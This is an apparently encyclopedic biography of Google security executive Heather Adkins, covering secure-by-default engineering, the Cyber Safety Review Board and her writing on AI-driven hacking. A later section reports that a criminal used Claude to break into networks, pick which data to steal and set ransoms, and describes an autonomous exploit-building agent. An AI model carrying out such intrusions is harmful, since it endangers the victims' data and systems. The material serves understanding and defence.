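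Her example is cross-site scripting, in which someone posts code as a comment on a website and the site sends it to other visitors' browsers. A programmer can prevent this by making the text harmless first, but has to remember to do so on every page. An auditor can look for places where someone forgot, but has to repeat the check regularly. The alternative is a page template that accepts only text which a trusted library has already made safe. If the programmer supplies raw text, the software won't build. The book's chapter on writing code covers a data type that works this way, called SafeHtml, and a similar one for database queries.

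This goes further than Chris Evans' 2007 plan to sort bugs by type, but it works best where one organization controls the tools that all its programmers use. When asked what she wished the industry had fixed by 2021, she named open-source software. Her example was dnsmasq, a small networking program built into an enormous number of devices. If it has a bug, she said, "we have to patch the whole world". No company can make all the manufacturers of those devices use a safe template.

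She also praised Chrome OS, Google's operating system for laptops, because it removes many of the openings malware needs and users can simply reset a compromised machine. She was promoting her employer's product, but the reasoning applies to any device with fewer functions. She pointed out that a hospital pump does not need to be able to run cryptocurrency software.

### Teams that expect to fail

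Adkins told Braue that a security team must be ready to fail, which Google had not been in its early years. She said its members should also be varied, because people solve problems differently and attackers are varied too. They should care about one another, since in a crisis nobody feels well and someone has to encourage the others.

Adkins noticed that many newcomers want to design safer systems and don't expect to be the ones who "clean it up when it breaks". She considers resilience the best skill a security worker can have apart from knowledge. By that she means the ability to lead in a terrible situation when nobody quite knows what to do.

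Adkins's claim that varied teams do better against varied attackers is plausible, but it is based on experience rather than research, and she gave Braue no comparison to support it. The book has the same weakness, which she and her co-authors acknowledge in the preface. They write that they support their technical advice with data but could not do so for culture, and that what worked at Google may not work elsewhere.

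### Does it work outside Google?

An obvious objection is that all this suits a company with Google's money and engineers. Google can write its own templates, rebuild any laptop in hours and spend ten years changing how its staff log in. In the preface, Adkins and her co-authors concede that some of the strategies need infrastructure that the reader's employer may not have.

Adkins' best-known answer is that "the foundation is culture, not necessarily technologies". Naraine had asked whether it was ever too late for a company whose systems were held together with duct tape. She replied that what matters is whether the leaders will commit to a long change, spend the money and have awkward conversations with staff, for instance about no longer logging in with just a password. Without that commitment, she said, a company will never have the appetite for a transformation that takes five or ten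 years.

This reply to the objection about size is only half convincing. Plenty of rich companies have neglected security, so money is evidently not enough. But leaders who take security seriously still can't hire specialists they can't afford, and Adkins says she has never had that problem at Google.

Her comments on small firms are more useful. A new company can rent its mail and servers from a large provider and never run the old office systems that cause so much trouble. Even a firm of 10 or 20 people, she said, gains from automatic checks on new code, because it has so few staff. She compares good security to a seatbelt, which comes with the car and works much the same in every model. Built-in security would help small companies, but it would also make them more dependent on providers like Google. Peer review is probably the easiest of the book's methods to copy, since it needs only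 two engineers.

### Reception

*Free Google Book*, a notice on High Scalability, an independent site about large computer systems, called Google's SRE series "excellent" and summed up the new volume as "reliability through the lens of security". It is more an announcement than a review, and its longer description of the book relies on comments by Oprea.

Most of the evidence that people use the book comes from Google. Adkins said on the podcast that publishers had translated it into many languages, and McGhee said he sends customers single chapters from the free edition. Adkins says the book is dense and recommends reading single chapters, or reading it one chapter at a time in a book club.

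## Vice president, government reviewer and voice on AI-driven attacks (2022–2026)

### Promotion and present post

Google promoted Adkins from senior director to vice president between February and mid-July 2022. On 3 February, SiliconANGLE's *DHS establishes Cyber Safety Review Board to elevate cybersecurity* (2022) listed her as senior director for security engineering. By 14 July, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was calling her vice president in the press release *DHS Cyber Safety Review Board Releases Unprecedented Report* (2022). CBS News used the old title that day, probably from an earlier biography. A 2022 profile by HSToday, a homeland security news site, used both titles.

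In November 2025 Adkins said on Google's podcast that she leads the company's Office of Cybersecurity Resilience, "overseeing all the great people working on security at Google". That description is incomplete, because other executives have overlapping jobs. Hansen (2025), in *Testimony of Royal Hansen*, introduced himself to Congress a month later as vice president of privacy, safety and security engineering. Zorz (2026), in *Google Cloud CISO talks agentic AI security*, interviewed Chris Betz, the chief information security officer (CISO) of Google's cloud business. These sources don't show who reports to whom.

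"CISO, Google" is probably not Adkins' official title. It appears in a SANS Institute press release (2026), which states that everyone listed represents only themselves. Google's author page gives her title as "VP, Security Engineering", as do a conference listing and a news report from 2026. The organizers may have wanted a label that other companies' security chiefs would recognize. No report that she had changed posts had surfaced by early December 2026.

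### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) in May 2021, and DHS launched it in February 2022. It was modeled on the US board that investigates plane crashes. About half of its 15 members were federal officials, and the rest came from private organizations. Robert Silvers, a senior DHS official, chaired the board. Adkins was deputy chair and the highest-ranking member from industry.

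The board could not punish anyone or force companies to answer questions. CISA, the DHS agency that ran the board, says in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that private members did not represent their employers.

Biden's order had told the board to start with the Russian espionage campaign known as SolarWinds, as PBS's *Homeland Security creates new cyber safety board to review hacks* noted at the launch. The White House and DHS chose Log4j instead. Log4j is a free program that records what other software is doing, and developers had built it into thousands of products. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a serious flaw in it that attackers could use to take control of machines over the internet. Somebody else made the flaw public before a fix was ready.

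The Cyber Safety Review Board heard from nearly 80 organizations and individuals in 90 days. Its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes how hard it was for many organizations to find out where they used Log4j, since nobody keeps a list of its users. One federal department spent 33,000 hours protecting its networks. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. It found fewer attacks than many experts had predicted, but acknowledged that nobody collects reliable figures.

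Adkins and Silvers signed the opening message, in which they call for "baking security by default into the platforms" that developers use. The wording may not be Adkins's, but she had made the same argument to Naraine a year earlier.

The second review, published in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers who extorted companies. CISA's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) describes their methods as fairly simple. They tricked people into giving them access and got around weak forms of two-step login. One method was the SIM swap, in which an attacker persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another phone, which receives the login codes. In a statement carried by Intelligence Community News' *CSRB releases report on Lapsus$ activities*, Adkins pointed to "the weaknesses with many current methods of authentication". The Federal Communications Commission adopted rules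 against SIM swapping that November, and its chairwoman said the rules followed the board's advice.

### The Microsoft review

Adkins did not take part in the board's third and best-known review, which examined an email breach in May and June 2023. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators linked to China, read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

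When someone logs in to an online mail service, the service issues a token, a small file that the browser presents instead of a password. The service signs each token with a secret key to show that it is genuine. The intruders had obtained a Microsoft signing key from 2016, so they could forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw made Microsoft's systems accept it for business and government mail too. The State Department noticed the intrusion first, using an alert it had written itself. Microsoft still didn't know how the intruders had obtained the key when the board finished its work in March 2024.

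The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, signed as deputy chair. Adkins is not among the 12 members listed as participants.

Adkins had recused herself because Google competes directly with Microsoft, Silvers said in a May 2024 interview, *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (Pell, Silvers and Patja, 2024; the automatic transcript spells her name "Atkins"). According to the board, the industry links Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, so Adkins may have faced some of the same intruders in 2009. Silvers did not mention this possibility in the interview.

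### The dispute over industry members

Some technology companies had objected to the board's makeup before the Microsoft report came out. Miller (2024), in *Written Testimony of John S. Miller*, testified to a Senate committee on behalf of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association with eighty member companies. Some of these companies valued the knowledge that security firms bring to such a board, but others feared that board members would favor their own employers, or appear to. They were especially worried about a proposal to give the board subpoena power. Only the federal members would have voted on subpoenas, but Miller thought companies would still distrust a board half made up of possible competitors. The Washington Times (2024) named Google among the companies with an executive on the board.

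Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, raised the complaint at a House hearing in June 2024. The Record's *Microsoft president tells lawmakers 'red lines' needed for nation-state attacks* (2024) quotes him as saying it was "probably a mistake" to appoint people who work for competitors of the company under review. A lawmaker replied that members from competing companies had stepped aside. Silvers had already told Pell about the other safeguards, saying that members disclosed their finances, that DHS ethics lawyers checked them before each review, and that members could not share what they learned with their employers.

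The reply is convincing for Adkins but less complete for Google. Google briefed the board on the Microsoft case, as did Mandiant, which Google has owned since 2022, and the board then judged Microsoft partly by the practices of its competitors. However, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft itself also gave briefings, and Smith accepted responsibility for every failing the board had listed.

Miller also relayed one company's suggestion that only officials should choose the incidents to review, which was already the case because the board's members could not pick their own. His request for openness about recusals was better founded. In January 2024 CISA said that DHS had recused four members from the Microsoft review, but it did not name them.

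### How the board's work ended

On 20 January 2025, the first day of the second Trump administration, DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025) reports that the acting secretary presented this in a memo as a way to stop wasting resources.

The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into US telephone networks. A dismissed member told Axios that the review was still at an early stage (*Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). Katie Moussouris, who had left the board the previous spring, expected that any new members would have to start again.

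Adkins presumably lost her seat that day, though none of these reports mentions her. CISA's undated *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* still lists her as deputy chair. It must be later than the Microsoft report, because it shows Rob Joyce running his own firm, while the report lists him at the National Security Agency.

President Trump's nominee for deputy secretary of DHS said the board would return "at the right time", according to MeriTalk's *DHS Nominee Says Cyber Safety Review Board Will Be Reconstituted*. Four Democratic senators later asked the department to revive it, MeriTalk reported.

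### The 2025 essay on autonomous hacking

In December 2024, a month before the board's dismissal, Adkins was fairly calm about attackers' use of AI. She told IST that she hadn't seen "anything novel" from them, largely because old tricks such as phishing still worked so well. She thought the side that got faster at finding software flaws would win, and that much would depend on how quickly defenders could fix them.

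Ten months later, Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) gave a much more alarming assessment in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. They warned that AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks on their own, could tip the balance completely toward attackers. Gadi Evron runs Knostic, an AI security company.

Most of their evidence came from the summer of 2025:

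- In June, the AI company XBOW took first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, where people report flaws for rewards, after submitting more than 1,000.
- In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to write its commands during the attack.
- In August, seven teams in a US government contest found 54 flaws in four hours of computing time.
- Also in August, the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much ransom to demand.

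Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. Finding flaws in a contest is easier than getting through a defended network unnoticed, and XBOW benefits from publicity about its own product. The Anthropic case is the most relevant, because the AI took part in nearly every stage of real crimes.

Defenders have long assumed that they would have some time to install a fix after a flaw became public, and that attackers could not easily use a flaw whose details were secret. Adkins and her co-authors think neither assumption holds any more, because an AI agent can work out an attack from very little information. They also argue that an agent only has to beat humans in any one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. They are less consistent about how good agents already are, writing that agents sometimes surpass elite human hackers but also that the most skilled people will probably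 keep an edge for now.

They then describe four phases in which defenders might catch up:

1. AI takes over the laborious parts of looking for flaws. Experts can work on harder problems, and more people can do the routine searching.
2. Companies turn this searching into a permanent operation, which the essay calls VulnOps.
3. Software makers build the search into their release process, so that they find and fix most flaws before customers get the product.
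4. Networks become "self-healing". An organization's own agents find and repair flaws in the software it runs, including software it bought from others.

The name VulnOps comes from DevOps, in which the same teams write and run software. A company that hires outside testers once a year learns about the flaws present during the test, but any later change to the code can add new ones. Under VulnOps, agents would continuously search all the company's software and report flaws to the people who fix them. This helps only if those people can fix flaws as fast as the agents find them.

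Adkins and her co-authors acknowledge that phase four raises the hardest questions. If a hospital's agent repairs a flaw in a vendor's program and the program then fails, it is unclear who is liable. The essay sets no date for this phase, but Adkins had told IST that she expected "relatively self healing" systems by 2050. She thought the technology would be ready sooner, but businesses, auditors and regulators would need time to trust it.

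The essay ends with the caveat "These are all speculations," which applies to the four phases and the feared shift toward attackers, but not to the incidents of that summer.

### Why she thought old defences would still help

Adkins was more measured on Google's podcast in November 2025. She said attackers were mainly using language models as office workers do, for example to write and translate phishing emails. Some had also begun using them to rewrite malware for each attack so antivirus software would not recognize it. She said defenders might soon begin to see an AI that could carry out a whole attack from a single instruction, although the essay had already cited Anthropic's case.

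Her advice was mostly familiar: install updates, use strong two-factor login and don't leave badly configured systems open to the internet. She also recommended several layers of defence, like the moat, walls and keep of a castle. She argued that AI hackers will "spend a lot of time trying things that don't work", just as language models can send people who use them for research in a useless direction.

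Extra layers of defense wear down AI agents much less than they wear down people. An attacker can run hundreds of agents at once and needs only one to succeed. But failed attempts leave traces, so extra layers still give defenders more chances to notice an attack.

She also took an idea from biology, which she studied at university. Some medical researchers look for a single fault that leads to many diseases, and she wants defenders to look for the equivalent in a network. Her example was the system that controls who has access to what.

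### The 2026 talk and the "Mythos-ready" briefing

In 2026 Adkins and Four Flynn, another Google vice president, gave a talk at [un]prompted, a conference on AI security. The listing for the talk, *Evaluating Threats & Automating Defense At Google* (Adkins and Flynn, 2026), gives little beyond the title and the speakers.

She was also one of more than 60 contributors to "The AI Vulnerability Storm", a briefing for security chiefs released on 14 April 2026. Evron was the lead author and wrote it with Rob T. Lee and Rich Mogull. The SANS Institute lists Adkins among the contributing authors, along with Schneier, but does not say which parts she worked on. The group produced the briefing over a single weekend in response to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers.

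The briefing's first recommendation is for organizations to point AI agents at their own code "this week". The longest deadline among its 11 actions is 12 months, for setting up a permanent VulnOps team. Six months earlier, Evron, Schneier and Adkins had written only that such a discipline "might emerge". The briefing also warns that security staff could burn out as reports of flaws multiply. The review board had already seen such burnout during Log4j.

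### The attacks of autumn 2026

Google's threat researchers announced in November 2026 that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, describes their main discovery, an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent. The system examined new software updates, identified the flaws they fixed and built attacks on computers that had not yet installed them. It could then try those attacks without a person directing each step. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google did not disclose how many organizations the attackers had breached.

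This supports the essay's warning about the time available to fix flaws. An update that protects one company also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then use it against another. The SANS Institute cites an estimate that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2019 to less than a day in 2026.

But the findings also support what Adkins said on the podcast. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that attackers were mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. Some AI-written attacks failed, and the tools often left traces that defenders could recognize. Installing updates therefore still works, but monthly updates are now too slow. Adkins had told IST in 2024 that organizations would have to get used to frequent, automatic updates, with a way to undo a bad one,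 which looks like her most useful prediction so far.

Google sells security products, so it has an interest in publicizing the threat. The account is more believable because Google admits the tools still have weaknesses.

### A 2029 target for post-quantum cryptography

On 25 March 2026, Google set a 2029 deadline for its move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC), encryption and signature methods designed to resist attack by quantum computers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration* (2026), Adkins and Sophie Schmieg, a senior cryptography engineer, wrote the announcement, *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*. They cite progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and new estimates of the resources a quantum computer would need to break current encryption.

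Encryption used to be the more urgent problem, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, when a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or made a piece of software, don't have this weakness, because a signature forged in the future can't be used to log in today.

However, every system that checks digital signatures must switch to a new method before such a quantum computer exists, because its owner could forge signatures immediately. The intruders at DigiNotar had to break into a certificate authority to get their forged certificates, but with a quantum computer they could have calculated the authority's secret key from its public one. Because the switch takes years, Adkins and Schmieg have prioritized authentication services and advise other companies to do the same. Android 17 is getting ML-DSA,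 a signature method from the US standards agency NIST.

Google's 2029 target is ambitious. Some estimates suggest such a change would take more than a decade, according to SiliconANGLE, and a 2022 White House memorandum gave federal agencies a goal of 2035.

Google based its 2029 target on forecasts about quantum computers. On 5 December 2026, in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two AI companies announced that they had used AI, not a quantum computer, to find weaknesses in some of today's cryptography. It is not known whether Google has changed its target since then.
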